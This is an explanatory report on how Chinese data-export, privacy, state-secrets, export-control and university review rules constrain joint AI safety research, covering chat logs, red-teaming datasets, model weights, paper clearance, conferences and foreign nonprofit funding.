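# Chinese data-export, security review and publication rules as constraints on joint AI research

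## What a joint AI safety project sends across the border

China's rules on sending information abroad come from several bodies of law that developed separately. Privacy law protects personal information, data security law protects data that matters to the state, secrecy law protects state secrets, and export controls restrict the transfer of certain technologies abroad. Other rules govern who may be told about newly discovered software flaws. AI safety research, which studies how AI systems fail or cause harm and how to prevent it, can fall under all of these rules because its materials include people's conversations with chatbots, deliberately dangerous test questions and the models themselves. When a group at a Chinese university works with a group abroad, each item they exchange may need a government review, a contract, a registration, an internal sign-off or none of these.

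### Five kinds of material

Data about people is the most obviously sensitive thing a project handles. It includes chat logs and the names, bank details and backgrounds of annotators, the people paid to label examples or rate a model's answers. Researchers need the logs to see how people misuse a model or are harmed by it, and they need to know who the annotators are because raters from different backgrounds disagree about what is harmful.

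Projects also exchange test prompts, labelled datasets and model outputs. Red-teaming, which means deliberately testing a model for harmful behaviour or weaknesses, uses collections of prompts. A labelled dataset adds a verdict to each item, such as "harmful" or "harmless". The two groups can compare results only if they use the same set. Outputs are the model's answers to the prompts and the evidence behind the scores, so a foreign group that never sees them has to take the Chinese group's scores on trust.

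Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. With the weights and the code, researchers can do things that outputs alone do not allow, such as tracing how an answer arises inside the model or retraining it to see whether its safeguards survive. Whoever holds the weights can also run and modify the model for any other purpose. The last category is unpublished findings, including drafts, lab notes and reports of weaknesses. Co-authors need them to check one another's work, and developers need to know about a weakness before an attacker finds it.

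These kinds of material overlap in practice, and the legal categories divide them differently. The Beijing Lawyers Association's *律师办理数据出境法律业务操作指引（2024）* (2024), a guide for lawyers who handle data exports, defines personal information as recorded information relating to an identified or identifiable person, excluding anonymised information. Sensitive personal information includes health, biometrics, religious belief, financial accounts, a person's movements and anything about a child under 14. A prompt in which a user describes an illness and gives a name is therefore sensitive personal information, even if the research team has filed it under "prompts". The guide defines important data as data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if someone leaked, altered or misused it, whether or not the data concerns a person.

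Much of what a safety project produces may be neither personal information nor important data. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of data and online services, said in answers published in April 2025 that the export regime mainly concerns these two classes and that other data may go abroad freely (summarised by the law firm Arnold & Porter, 2025). On that view, a thousand invented prompts about fictional people would need no data-export procedure, though they might still raise a question under the technology or secrecy rules.

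### When data counts as having left

An outbound transfer can occur even if the data stays on a server in China. The CAC explained the term in a July 2022 interview, 中国网信网's *《数据出境安全评估办法》答记者问*, when it issued its first full procedure for reviewing data exports. The term includes moving or storing abroad data that an organisation collected or generated in its mainland operations, as well as keeping that data on a server in China where institutions or individuals outside the country can access or call it up.

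The official guide to filing contracts for personal information exports, *个人信息出境标准合同备案指南（第二版）*, describes remote access as querying, retrieving, downloading or exporting data. It also counts it as an outbound transfer when an organisation abroad, even one without a Chinese partner, handles the personal information of people in China in circumstances covered by Article 3 of the privacy law. That article applies to foreign organisations that offer products or services to people in China or analyse their behaviour. A foreign laboratory that recruited chatbot users in Shanghai directly over the internet could therefore be making an outbound transfer by itself.

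Both texts say that people abroad *can* reach the data. Read literally, that wording covers an account on a shared server, even if its owner never logs in. That reading also covers ordinary research arrangements, such as a shared code notebook with the chat logs attached, or a results dashboard that lets a colleague in London open individual conversations.

Whether access counts as a transfer depends on where the person reading the data is. The third edition of the CAC's guide to security assessments uses the same phrase about overseas access. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, dates this edition to 27 June 2025. The CAC answered a question about the phrase in October 2025. According to Zhou's *China's Cross-Border Data Transfer*, the answer was that "overseas" refers to the place where access occurs, so no transfer happens if a foreign institution's employee reads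 the data while physically in China and takes none of it out. A visiting researcher can therefore read logs in Beijing without a transfer, though opening the same logs from home would be one. The answer does not cover the reverse case, in which a Chinese team member opens the server from a hotel at a conference abroad. The same reasoning suggests that this is a transfer, and a cautious university would presumably treat it as one.

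Hong Kong and Macau count as outside the border. The Chinese texts use the term *jingwai*, "outside the border", which is wider than "in a foreign country". *China's strict border controls extended to data*, published by the law firm Linklaters as the privacy law took effect in 2021, counts transfers from the mainland to a company's own affiliates in Hong Kong as cross-border. Chen (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, likewise places Macau and Taiwan outside the territory in which certain data must stay. A mainland group that shares chat logs with a partner at a Hong Kong university is therefore exporting them, although both institutions are in China.

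### Who decides

No single office clears a joint project. The central body for data is the CAC. Its Data Management Bureau both designs the export rules and has the power to approve exports, according to Geopolitechs' *China's head of top data security regulator*. The bureau's strictest control is the security assessment, which certain transfers must pass before they happen. For smaller transfers of personal information, an institution can instead sign the standard contract, a government-written agreement with the foreign recipient, and file it with the CAC's provincial office. It can also seek certification, in which an accredited body approves the exporter. The CAC shares rule-making for certification with the market regulator, according to Xinhua's *China improves regulations on personal information outbound transfer* (2025).

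The police and industry ministries also help write data rules. In June 2026 both joined the CAC in issuing measures on risk assessments for network data, according to 新浪科技's *国家网信办等三部门联合公布《网络数据安全风险评估办法》* (2026). A month later the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security simplified the privacy duties of organisations that handle the personal information of fewer than 100,000 people. The University of Hong Kong's *PIPL China Simplifies Compliance for Small-Scale Personal Information Handlers* (2026) explains the change to staff.

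The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the science ministry regulate technology exports through the export catalogue, a list of technologies that may not leave China or may leave only under licence. On 16 October 2026 they published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies (商务部, 2026). Until the final list takes effect, anyone exporting a technology on the draft must first register on MOFCOM's online platform.

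State secrets fall under separate agencies, the National Administration of State Secrets Protection and the local secrecy bureaus below it. The education ministry supervises universities and runs some of the leading ones directly.

The Chinese university does most of the compliance work. The data rules bind the organisation that handles the data, so in a university project the university normally signs the contract and applies for the assessment. It also carries out the secrecy review, a check that a paper, dataset or talk contains no state or work secrets before it is released. Public funding adds another duty. STINT's *China's data protection laws and their implications for research collaborations*, an overview by a Swedish foundation for academic exchange, describes rules from 2018 that require those who produce scientific data with public money to classify it and decide how confidential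 it is and for how long. A foreign partner may never deal with a ministry, and may notice these steps only as a delay at the Chinese university.

### The main rules by date

Kaffenberger and Morgenstern (2021), in *China's specific regulatory framework on data*, a guide for European research bodies, note that Chinese laws are relatively unspecific and need later rules to make them concrete. The table therefore starts with laws, followed by the regulations from the State Council, China's cabinet, that fill them in, and then by ministry measures and filing guides. For instance, the network data regulations of 2025 rank directly below the cybersecurity, data security and privacy laws, as JETRO's *ネットワークデータ安全管理条例* (2025) explains. For the security assessment, Mondaq describes a filing guide that set out the methods, paperwork and template forms. Published answers to questions, like those of April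 2025, rank lowest. Arnold & Porter note that they are not legally binding, but they are often the only place where the regulator explains what a phrase means.

The rules have loosened as well as tightened. Sacks, Zeng and Webster (2024) found in *Moving Data, Moving Target* that the March 2024 provisions eased restrictions for many businesses while emphasizing the CAC's authority over high-risk areas.

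| In force | Rule | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Cybersecurity Law | Network security; introduces the term "important data" |
| 17 March 2018 | Measures for the Management of Scientific Data | Classification of publicly funded research data |
| 1 December 2020 | Export Control Law | Military, nuclear and dual-use items, with related technical data |
| 1 September 2021 | Data Security Law | All data, graded by importance to the state |
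| 1 September 2021 | Rules on vulnerabilities in network products | Reporting and disclosure of software flaws |
| 1 November 2021 | Personal Information Protection Law | Privacy, including transfers abroad |
| 1 September 2022 | Security assessment measures | The CAC's review of certain data exports |
| 1 June 2023 | Standard contract measures | Smaller exports of personal information |
| 1 July 2023 | Counter-Espionage Law, revised | Documents and data bearing on national security and interests |
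| 22 March 2024 | Provisions on cross-border data flows | Exemptions, among them one for academic cooperation |
| 1 May 2024 | State Secrets Law, revised | State secrets and work secrets |
| 1 January 2025 | Network data security regulations | Detail under the three main data laws |
| 1 January 2026 | Certification measures | Approval of exporters of personal information |
| 20 August 2026 | Network data risk assessment measures | Risk assessments by data handlers |
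| 1 September 2026 | Simplified measures for small handlers | Lighter privacy duties below 100,000 people |
| 16 October 2026 | MOFCOM Announcement No. 48 | Draft AI entries for the export catalogue; registration before export |

### Data, technology and secrets

Data controls depend on what the information is about and who could be harmed if it leaked. A chat log is personal information because of the person in it, regardless of the skill or equipment used to produce it. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026 Comparisons* (2026) describes the relationship between the privacy law and neighbouring laws as complex but complementary, with the Data Security Law setting a baseline for both personal and non-personal data.

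Controls on technology depend on what the recipient would be able to do afterwards. The Export Control Law covers military, nuclear and dual-use items and, as Kaffenberger and Morgenstern note, technical information connected with them. The export catalogue, which rests on separate foreign trade legislation, also reaches civilian technology, and MOFCOM has put its draft AI entries there. In an interview that Xie and Huang (谢 and 黄, 2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, the ministry's spokesperson said the test for those entries is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count, but letting people abroad query it through an app, a website or a programming interface would not.

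Remote access is therefore treated differently under the data and technology controls. Querying a database of chat logs in Beijing from abroad is an outbound data transfer, but querying a restricted model there exports no technology, because the weights stay in China and only the model's answers leave. At least under MOFCOM's controls, this makes it much easier for a safety project to test a Chinese model from outside than to examine its internals.

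Information is a state secret if an authority has classified it or if it falls within a field that the law protects, and it remains one whether it is in a file, on a slide or in someone's memory. The limits of what people must protect are unclear, because STINT notes that the 2023 Counter-Espionage Law requires them to guard material related to "national security and interests" as they would state secrets, but does not define national interests.

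One file can fall under all of these controls. Suppose a joint team has a model search for weaknesses in a hospital's software and keeps the full log. Patient records in the log are sensitive personal information. The log may also record the method in enough detail for others to repeat it, and Xie and Huang list AI-assisted vulnerability discovery among the technologies that MOFCOM proposes to restrict. If the hospital belongs to the army, part of the log may also be a state secret. Anonymising the patient records would satisfy the privacy law but wouldn't change whether the method can be exported. An export licence for the method wouldn't cover the patient records, and neither step would allow the team to export a state secret.

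MOFCOM's draft excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so the proposed controls would not cover a method in a published article. The word "already" leaves some doubt about whether the exclusion applies to a manuscript that a Chinese author emails to a foreign co-author a month before publication. Publication does not resolve restrictions on patient details or state secrets, because it discloses them to every reader, so Chinese institutions do their secrecy check before submission.

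## Secrecy review and university approval of foreign partners

China had secrecy rules for scientists long before it had data laws. The government issued an order on secrecy in science and technology in 1995, which the science ministry and the National Administration of State Secrets Protection replaced with the *科学技术保密规定* (2015). The provisions cover matters in research plans, projects and results that relate to national security and interests and have been classified through the legal procedure.

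The procedure comes from the State Secrets Law. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), a side-by-side comparison of the law's 2010 and 2024 texts, shows that its basic scheme has stayed the same. The law sets three levels of secrecy, which normally last for up to 10, 20 and 30 years. The person handling a matter proposes a level, and the head of the organisation, or an official the head has named, approves it. An organisation that lacks the power to classify something must protect it at once and ask the body above it to decide. Unclassified work can therefore be frozen temporarily because someone suspects it should be classified.

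Tsinghua University's rules on classified theses, *清华大学研究生学位论文保密管理办法* (2021), require a decision on classification before the student formally presents the thesis topic. The student applies, the supervisor proposes a level, and the department's classification officer decides. If the secret comes from a project outside the university, the outside organisation is responsible for protecting it. A foreign group planning to work with a Tsinghua student can reasonably ask at the outset whether the thesis is classified, since the university should know by then.

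### The 2018 measures on scientific data

Secrecy law protects a small amount of information very strictly. In March 2018 the State Council, China's cabinet, added rules for a much larger body of material. The *Measures for the Management of Scientific Data* (2018) govern how scientific data is collected, processed, shared and used with government funding. They cover raw and derived data from basic research, applied research and experiments, which would include the labelled prompts and test results of an AI safety project on a state grant.

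Data is open by default, and institutions may close it only in exceptional cases. They must grade their data, set the conditions for access and publish a catalogue of what is open. The default does not cover data involving state secrets, national security, the public interest, trade secrets or personal privacy. An institution that needs to release such data must first review the purpose and the recipient's qualifications.

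Three duties matter most to a joint project:

- **Deposit before foreign publication.** When authors use publicly funded data in a paper for a foreign academic journal and have to supply the data with it, they must first hand the data to their own institution for "unified management". The deadline is the paper's publication, so the journal may already have the manuscript by then.
- **Approval for state secrets.** An institution that needs to give a foreign partner data involving state secrets must tell the department above it what data it wants to provide, how much and why. If the department approves, the institution signs a confidentiality agreement with the recipient.
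- **Internal review of other data.** Institutions must have a security and secrecy review for data they provide to outsiders. The Measures leave its design to them and set no time limit.

The deposit rule requires authors to hand over a copy but does not mention permission. It refers to journals, whereas AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences and as preprints, which are papers posted online before or without peer review. Read literally, the rule does not apply to those routes. A university could still cover them, because the same article requires institutions to set up a system for handing in the data behind academic papers at home and abroad.

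*Scientific Data Could Be Trapped in China Under New Rules*, a Caixin Global opinion piece by Henry Chen, a partner at the law firm Dentons in Shanghai, argues that the Measures apply only where government money supports the data work. On his reading, a Shanghai research centre funded solely by Tesla could send its data to the United States, subject to the Cybersecurity Law and a few other laws. Chen was replying to the many commentators who read the Measures as much harsher. Their articles warned of another "Great Wall", this time around data, and their main fear was that foreign-owned institutions in China would need government approval to send their own data home. Some took the rules for retaliation against American trade policy.

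Chen was right about the main point, but the Measures also require people to submit privately funded data, under the relevant rules, if it involves state secrets, national security or the public interest. "Public interest" is broad enough that it could cover a dataset on how chatbots fail users in distress. This is again a duty to submit data to the Chinese authorities, not a ban on sending it abroad.

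Chen replied that a university's participation would be enough to bring a project under the Measures, because the state owns nearly all Chinese universities. That reading seems too strong, since the Measures' coverage depends on budget support for the activity and the text doesn't mention who owns the institution. The distinction may not help much in practice, because a project that a foreign foundation pays for may still involve a professor on a state salary and a state laboratory's computers, and a cautious university would treat that as public support.

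Local rules can extend the scope further. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019), the largest state research body, applied the Measures to all its institutes and added that data from projects with other funding may follow the same rules. An institute can therefore choose to treat privately funded data as if it were publicly funded.

### How a paper gets clearance

The legal duty to check a paper for secrets before release is narrower than university practice suggests. The 2010 State Secrets Law required organisations that published information only to follow the secrecy rules. The 2024 revision, according to the text in NPC Observer, requires state bodies and organisations that deal with state secrets to review information for secrets before making it public. This duty clearly covers a university with defence contracts. It is less certain whether it covers a college with no classified work,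 but universities commonly write secrecy rules for all their staff and students.

The steps differ between universities, but approval usually starts with the authors and their supervisor. On a submission form from the Beijing Institute of Technology (2026), the authors give the paper's title, the journal or conference, and the grant that funded the work. They all sign a statement that they have not plagiarised, have not submitted the paper elsewhere, and agree on the order of names. Taken literally, this includes foreign co-authors. The supervisor then signs that the paper is good enough to submit. Because these first signatures concern honesty and quality, a Chinese colleague who mentions "university approval" may not mean a secrecy review.

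The secrecy check starts in the department. Under the *西北农林科技大学保密工作暂行办法*, the secrecy rules of Northwest A&F University, every department has a small secrecy group led by the department head, with one to three part-time secrecy officers. The group carries out the department's reviews. A university secrecy committee ranks above it, works under the university's Communist Party committee, and approves foreign exchanges and publicity. The rules list scientific papers among the items that can carry secret information.

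Most papers should pass quickly at this level, since a reviewer only has to confirm that the work did not come from a classified project and contains nothing on the official lists of secret matters. Doubtful cases take longer. At Northwest A&F, the department must first protect the material and then report to the university committee, which asks higher secrecy authorities for a ruling. The university's rules set no deadline for any of these steps, so a foreign co-author with a conference deadline should ask about the review early.

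Reviewers also have a reason to be careful. Guangdong Polytechnic Normal University (2012) followed the principle that whoever releases information reviews it and answers for it, with department heads bearing the first responsibility. Officials can expect trouble for wrongly clearing a secret but probably not for holding up a harmless paper for a month, which would encourage delay even if the law did not require it.

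If a paper passes the review, the institution may stamp a certificate for the publisher. The *Journal of Radars* (2024) certificate covers the paper's text, figures, data, algorithms and promotional material. The secrecy office of the first author's institution stamps it. Another Chinese journal, *Systems Engineering and Electronics*, asks for a similar stamped form with each submission. Authors who have not yet had a review can instead upload a pledge signed by all of them, so the review does not always come before submission.

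Both journals publish in fields close to defence, and their practice may be stricter than that of most AI researchers. Foreign AI journals and conferences do not ask for a Chinese secrecy stamp, so the Chinese university has to identify the papers that need review. How reliably it does so depends on whether authors tell it what they are submitting.

#### Preprints, code and talks

The 2024 law refers to information that an organisation intends to make public, whatever the format. That would include preprints and public code repositories, so a university that reviews journal papers has good reason to review these too. The *Journal of Radars* certificate already covers data and algorithms. Review may miss code that a professor uploads to a personal account, because the professor may not regard it as a publication by the university. The Northwest A&F rules do not mention preprints or code.

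The same radar journal has a 2023 certificate for academic talks, on which the speaker's institution confirms that the talk contains no state secrets and that the speaker may give it in public. Authors submitting to an aerospace forum, the 航天雁栖论坛 (2018), had to obtain a stamp from a body with authority to classify information. News about research can also need clearance. On a form from the Xi'an Institute of Optics and Precision Mechanics, four offices sign off on a research story for the institute's website, and the applicant states whether it involves state secrets or technical secrets.

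Some institutions also use secrecy review to protect commercial value. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences lets students delay the release of a thesis that contains no state secrets but may lead to a patent or a technology sale. The institute's secrecy committee decides on the delay, which normally lasts no more than two years and can be extended by one year. During that time the student needs the supervisor's consent and then the institute's approval before publishing papers or announcing the work. A secrecy committee can therefore hold back a paper on a new method for monitoring language models on purely commercial grounds.

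In a joint project, a secrecy violation can occur before publication, when the Chinese author sends a draft to the foreign one. The State Secrets Law controls giving secrets to anyone abroad, as well as publishing them, and bans sending them over the internet without approved protection. If a draft contained a secret, a review just before submission would come too late. A group whose work is anywhere near a classified project would do better to have the raw material cleared before sharing it.

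### Work secrets and the law of 2024

Chinese universities also protect information that is not a state secret. Guangdong Polytechnic Normal University's 2012 secrecy rules call such information a "work secret" or "internal matter" and forbid anyone to spread it without approval. Yangtze University (2016) describes internal matters as unsuitable for disclosure for a certain time. Northwest A&F uses almost the same words and lists research, personnel and foreign affairs among the areas where internal matters may arise.

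The 2024 revision brought this campus practice into the State Secrets Law. Article 64 covers matters that an organisation produces or obtains in its work and that are not state secrets but would have some adverse effect if leaked. Organisations must take necessary measures to protect them, and the article leaves the details to separate rules.

Work secrets are harder for researchers to predict than state secrets. A state secret has a level, a term and an official who approved it. The Northwest A&F rules set no such grades for internal matters and require only that the department producing a document mark it as internal. In a safety project, that label could plausibly apply to an evaluation that a ministry commissioned, or to minutes about the failure of a chatbot that the university runs for its students. Ordinary experimental results fit the definition less well, but "some adverse effect"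 is broad enough that a cautious reviewer could include them.

Two other changes affect AI work. Secrecy authorities must now guard against leaks from combining separate pieces of data, and organisations must protect any combination that amounts to a state secret. A test set built from hundreds of individually harmless documents about power stations could be such a combination. The provision on giving secrets to foreigners now also covers organisations that foreign bodies have set up in China. Giving a secret file to a foreign nonprofit's Beijing office is therefore treated like giving it to the nonprofit's headquarters, even if the file never leaves the city.

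STINT reported that the draft of this revision, published in October 2023, added to foreign researchers' worries about working in China. A comparison of the old and new laws supports a more limited worry. The revision adds duties around secrets, and its article on work secrets gives national backing to restrictions that universities had previously written for themselves. But it keeps the 2010 definition of a state secret and the 2010 list of fields that can contain one, which already included "secrets in science and technology". It also requires the authorities to keep the scope of secrecy necessary and reasonable, and organisations must now review their secrets every year rather than just "regularly".

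### Agreements, visitors and conferences

The university has to accept a foreign partner before there is a joint paper to review. Emails between professors may be enough to start work, but an agreement in the university's name goes through its administration. Zhejiang University's *浙江大学合同管理办法（试行）* (2018) divides responsibility for a contract between the department that wants it and the office that handles that type of contract. The legal office reviews major contracts that go to the university's leadership. The rules cover contracts from signing to filing, including those that departments sign in their own names. They are general contract rules that do not treat foreign partners with special suspicion, and most of them would be familiar to a foreign university's contracts office.

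Visits by foreign researchers also involve the immigration authorities. According to the legal manual of Huairou Science City (2026), a research district in Beijing, the Chinese employer must register and apply online for a foreign researcher's work documents. The invitation letter for the high-level talent visa must describe the research collaboration and how long it will last. Embassies usually issue this visa within 5 to 10 working days, so the paperwork need not be slow once the host has decided to apply.

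Secrecy rules also apply inside the laboratory. Tsinghua's guide to approval of international conferences, *国际会议正式报批管理*, includes a pledge in which organisers promise to keep visiting foreign scholars and students away from secret areas and projects, and from classified or "non-official" information. "Non-official" could cover a shared folder of half-finished results, which is what a visiting collaborator comes to work on. Hosts presumably do not apply the term so literally, because doing so would make it impossible to host visitors.

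Conferences take the most planning. Tsinghua's procedure applies to any conference, forum, seminar or exchange meeting that a university unit holds in mainland China with participants from at least two countries. The application form also has boxes for online and hybrid meetings. A natural science meeting is "major" if it has at least 300 foreign guests or 800 total participants. An AI safety workshop for 40 people would normally fall well below both thresholds.

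Even for the small workshop, a member of the department enters the details, its administrative staff check them, and then its heads of foreign affairs and of secrecy each review them. The university's international office next examines the application, and may ask other offices, such as the propaganda department, to agree, before sending it to the authority above the university. No department may promise to host the meeting until that authority approves.

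The application must reach the higher authority at least three months before the organisers announce or commit to the meeting, or four months for a major conference or a meeting of any size on a sensitive subject. Tsinghua asks for the application documents five to ten working days before that. A department planning to announce an ordinary workshop on 1 September should therefore apply by late May. The meeting must already be in the annual plan, and if the department later changes the theme, place or date, it has to apply again.

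The form does not define "sensitive" and provides only a yes-or-no box with space for an explanation. A session on how language models might influence elections seems likely to count, while one on mathematical proofs about neural networks does not. If a meeting has sensitive content, Chinese speakers must bring a certificate from their own institution that their paper contains neither secrets nor sensitive material. This university requirement goes beyond the secrecy law, since a paper can be politically awkward without containing a secret. Organisers must also monitor what people say during the sessions and report problems.

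### Money and activities from overseas nonprofits

Western foundations and nonprofit institutes fund a good deal of AI safety research. China regulates them separately, under the Law on the Administration of Activities of Overseas Non-Governmental Organisations, which took effect on 1 January 2017 and put the police in charge of registration. The law covers nonprofit bodies from outside the mainland, such as foundations and think tanks.

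To work in China, such a body must either open a representative office or carry out a temporary activity, lasting up to a year, with a Chinese partner such as a public university. A representative office needs a Chinese government department or authorised organisation as its sponsor and supervisor. For a temporary activity, the partner obtains any necessary approvals and files the activity with the police at least 15 days before it starts. The activity's funding must go through the partner's bank account and be accounted for separately.

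Without registration or a filing, a foreign nonprofit may not run activities in China or pay others to run them, and Chinese organisations and individuals may not accept its money for them. An unregistered foundation in California, for example, can fund a Shanghai professor's summer school on AI safety if the professor's university agrees to file the event. This lets university administrators veto the grant, even if the professor won it on merit.

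Article 53 of the law leaves exchanges between foreign and Chinese schools, hospitals, and institutes for natural science and engineering research to other state rules. A joint project between a British and a Chinese university would normally fall under those rules. An independent nonprofit laboratory that studies AI safety is harder to classify. It could argue that it is an engineering research institute, but if it also publishes policy proposals, it looks much like a think tank. The Chinese partner would be wise to confirm with the local police which rules apply before any money is transferred.

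At Tsinghua, if an overseas nonprofit attends or sponsors a meeting, the organisers must submit a profile of it with their application. After the meeting is approved, they complete the police filing and give the filing letter to the international office two to three weeks before the event. Even a safety nonprofit sending only one speaker should therefore tell its hosts early what kind of organisation it is.

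### The central review of COVID-19 papers in 2020

In 2020 the government showed that it could also control papers by subject. That April, CNN reported that Fudan University in Shanghai and the China University of Geosciences in Wuhan had posted notices online about COVID-19 research and then removed them. According to the notices, university academic committees had to vet all papers on COVID-19 before submission. Papers on the origin of the virus then had to go to the education ministry's science and technology department, which passed them to a task force under the State Council. Authors could submit these papers to a journal only after the task force agreed.

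In December 2020 the Associated Press reported, based on internal government documents, that researchers needed the task force's approval to publish any data or research on the virus's origins. The order applied even if no one had classified the results as state secrets, and officials in Beijing could still block publication by a team that had passed its university's ordinary checks.

The 2018 Measures, the Northwest A&F secrecy rules and Tsinghua's conference procedure do not single out AI. This is only weak evidence that AI has no equivalent of the 2020 order, because such an order would not appear in general rules. The government sent the 2020 order through internal channels, and the public first learned its details because two universities put their notices online. If the government did the same for a subject such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, a foreign co-author would probably notice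 only that a finished paper was no longer progressing toward publication.

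## 2021: the laws on personal information, data security and software vulnerabilities

Between September and November 2021, China brought into force the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and a set of rules on vulnerabilities in network products. Unlike the 2020 order on COVID-19 papers, these rules were public and apply to research on any subject. The two laws govern the chat logs, annotator records and datasets that a safety project collects. The vulnerability rules govern what project members may tell others about faulty software, and possibly about faulty AI models.

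### Who must follow the privacy law

The Personal Information Protection Law applies to anyone who handles personal information in China (Article 3). Creemers and Webster's English translation for Stanford University's DigiChina project, *Translation* (2021), uses "handling" for everything from collecting and storing data to disclosing and deleting it (Article 4). The National People's Congress' official English text, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), uses "processing" instead.

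The law directly covers foreign laboratories that serve people in China or analyse what they do. Such a laboratory must set up an office or appoint a representative in China and report the name of that office or representative to the authorities (Article 53). If the laboratory violates Chinese citizens' rights over their information, or harms national security or the public interest, the CAC can limit or forbid transfers of personal information to it (Article 42). Article 2 of the 2025 network data security regulations repeats the test for whether a foreign group is covered.

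The article makes no exception to that test for small studies. On a plain reading, it covers a researcher in Canada who downloads a public collection of Chinese chat logs and counts how often users ask for dangerous advice, because that researcher is analysing what people in China do. The CAC seems very unlikely to expect the researcher to appoint a representative in China.

In most joint projects the Chinese partner collects the data, but if both partners decide why and how to use the logs, both are handlers. They must agree on who does what, and they are jointly liable for any harm (Article 20). A user in Chengdu could therefore claim compensation from the Chinese university for a leak in Toronto.

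If the foreign group only performs a task set by the Chinese group, it must keep to the agreed purpose, work under the Chinese group's supervision, and get permission before passing the work to anyone else (Article 21). This arrangement would be too narrow for scientists who want to test new ideas on the same logs later, so both sides of a true research partnership will usually be handlers.

### Legal bases and the lack of a research exception

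Anyone handling personal information needs one of the seven legal bases listed in Article 13 of the Personal Information Protection Law. The first is the person's consent. The next four cover contracts with the person and staff management, statutory duties, emergencies, and news reporting in the public interest. The sixth allows reasonable use of information that is already lawfully public, and the seventh covers other circumstances provided for in laws and regulations.

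The Personal Information Protection Law does not list research among the grounds for using personal information without consent. A public university could argue that research is one of its statutory duties, but the information must be "necessary" for the duty, and few studies of chatbot users would clearly pass that test. Chinese researchers who want private chat logs therefore depend mainly on consent.

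The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also has no separate legal basis for research, but it gives researchers more options than the Chinese law. A university can often rely on a task in the public interest, and a private laboratory on its legitimate interests unless the individual's rights override them. The GDPR generally treats reusing data for research as compatible with the original purpose of collection. It also allows research on health and other sensitive data without consent where European or national law provides safeguards. The Chinese law has no equivalent research provisions.

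The effect is greatest on data that has already been collected. Suppose a chatbot company in Hangzhou has a million conversations collected to run its service, and a university wants to study them with a group in London. Before sharing the logs, the company must tell each user the university's name, contact details, purpose and methods, and obtain separate consent (Article 23). The university must then tell each user the same things about the London group, explain how to exercise their rights against it, and obtain separate consent again (Article 39). Separate consent must be specific to the one thing being agreed to, so a line in the general terms of use is not enough. The company might combine the two requests in a single message, but it would still have to reach the users, and many would not reply.

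Complying is much easier in a new study, because researchers who recruit 300 volunteers to talk to a chatbot can name the London group on the consent form and explain the transfer beforehand. The law therefore encourages joint projects to use volunteers, although volunteers who know they are being observed may not misuse a chatbot as real users do.

People may also withdraw consent at any time (Article 15). What researchers did with the data beforehand remains lawful, but they must then delete it or, if deletion is technically hard, only store and secure it (Article 47). A joint team therefore needs a way to find one person's conversations in both countries. Article 47 does not settle what happens to a model that the team has already trained on those conversations.

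The university needs annotators' names and bank details to pay them, and the basis for contracts lets it use these without consent. If it also sends information about their backgrounds to London so that both groups can study disagreement between annotators, Article 39 appears to require separate consent. But the last sentence of Article 13 removes the need for consent wherever another basis applies, and a lawyer could read it as covering transfers abroad too. Even then, the university would have to show that sending this information abroad was necessary for the contract. Asking the annotators for consent takes little effort and avoids having to argue over how the two articles fit together.

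A team may process sensitive personal information only if it has a specific purpose and a real need, protects the information strictly and obtains separate consent (Articles 28 and 29). Users mention their illnesses, debts and religion unprompted, so a team collecting open-ended conversations should assume from the start that it will hold such information. If a user is under 14, a parent or guardian must consent (Article 31), which is harder to plan for because logs rarely show a user's age.

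Researchers may make reasonable use of chatbot conversations that users have posted online themselves, unless the user clearly refuses. They need consent if the use would greatly affect the user's rights and interests (Article 27). Releasing private logs as an open dataset requires separate consent to disclosure (Article 25). An open release also makes the logs available abroad, so consent to one foreign partner's access does not cover it.

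### The impact assessment and the routes abroad

The Chinese group must carry out an impact assessment before sending personal information abroad (Article 55). Handling sensitive information, giving personal information to another handler or publishing it also requires an assessment, so most joint projects would need one even if the data stayed in China. The group must examine whether its purpose and methods are lawful, legitimate and necessary, how the work could affect the people concerned, and whether its safeguards match the risk (Article 56). It must keep the assessment report for at least three years. In a study of chatbot misuse, necessity would probably be the hardest part to show, because the group has to explain why scores or invented prompts would not be enough.

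Article 38 gives three main routes for exporting personal information: the security assessment, certification and the standard contract. It also allows other conditions set by laws, regulations or the CAC's rules. Whatever the route, the Chinese group must take measures to ensure that the recipient protects the information to the Chinese standard. Article 40 covers operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power and telecommunications networks, and handlers of very large amounts of personal information. They must store personal information in China and pass the security assessment before exporting any, unless the rules exempt them.

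When the law took effect in November 2021, the CAC had not yet issued final procedures for any of the three routes. A university could write an impact assessment and collect consent, but it couldn't sign a standard contract because the official text did not exist.

### Why chat logs are hard to anonymise

Anonymising the logs would avoid all of this, since the law does not cover anonymised information (Article 4). Under Article 73, de-identified data does not identify a specific person without additional information, whereas anonymised data must make identification impossible and the process must be irreversible. The law treats de-identification only as a safeguard, alongside encryption (Article 51), so de-identified data is still personal information and needs a legal route for export.

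Researchers often call data "anonymised" when the law would call it de-identified. If a team replaces each user's name in its chat logs with a code and keeps the list that matches codes to names, it has de-identified the logs. Destroying the list helps but may not make the logs anonymous, because the conversations themselves can identify people.

Software can find phone numbers, email addresses and identity card numbers fairly reliably because they have regular patterns. Names are harder to find, especially in Chinese, which has no capital letters and builds names from ordinary characters. Details that identify someone only in combination are harder still. A user who mentions being the only heart surgeon in a small county town and having twins at a certain school would be easy to find even without a name. Grouping several conversations under one code makes users easier to identify, because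 each conversation adds another detail.

In 2006 the American internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, replacing each name with a number. Reporters at *The New York Times* soon identified one of the users, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. A conversation with a chatbot usually contains far more information about a person than a list of searches.

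Chat logs also contain information about people who never used the chatbot, such as a violent husband or a dishonest boss a user wants advice about. The user's consent doesn't cover these people, and the researchers have no practical way of asking for theirs.

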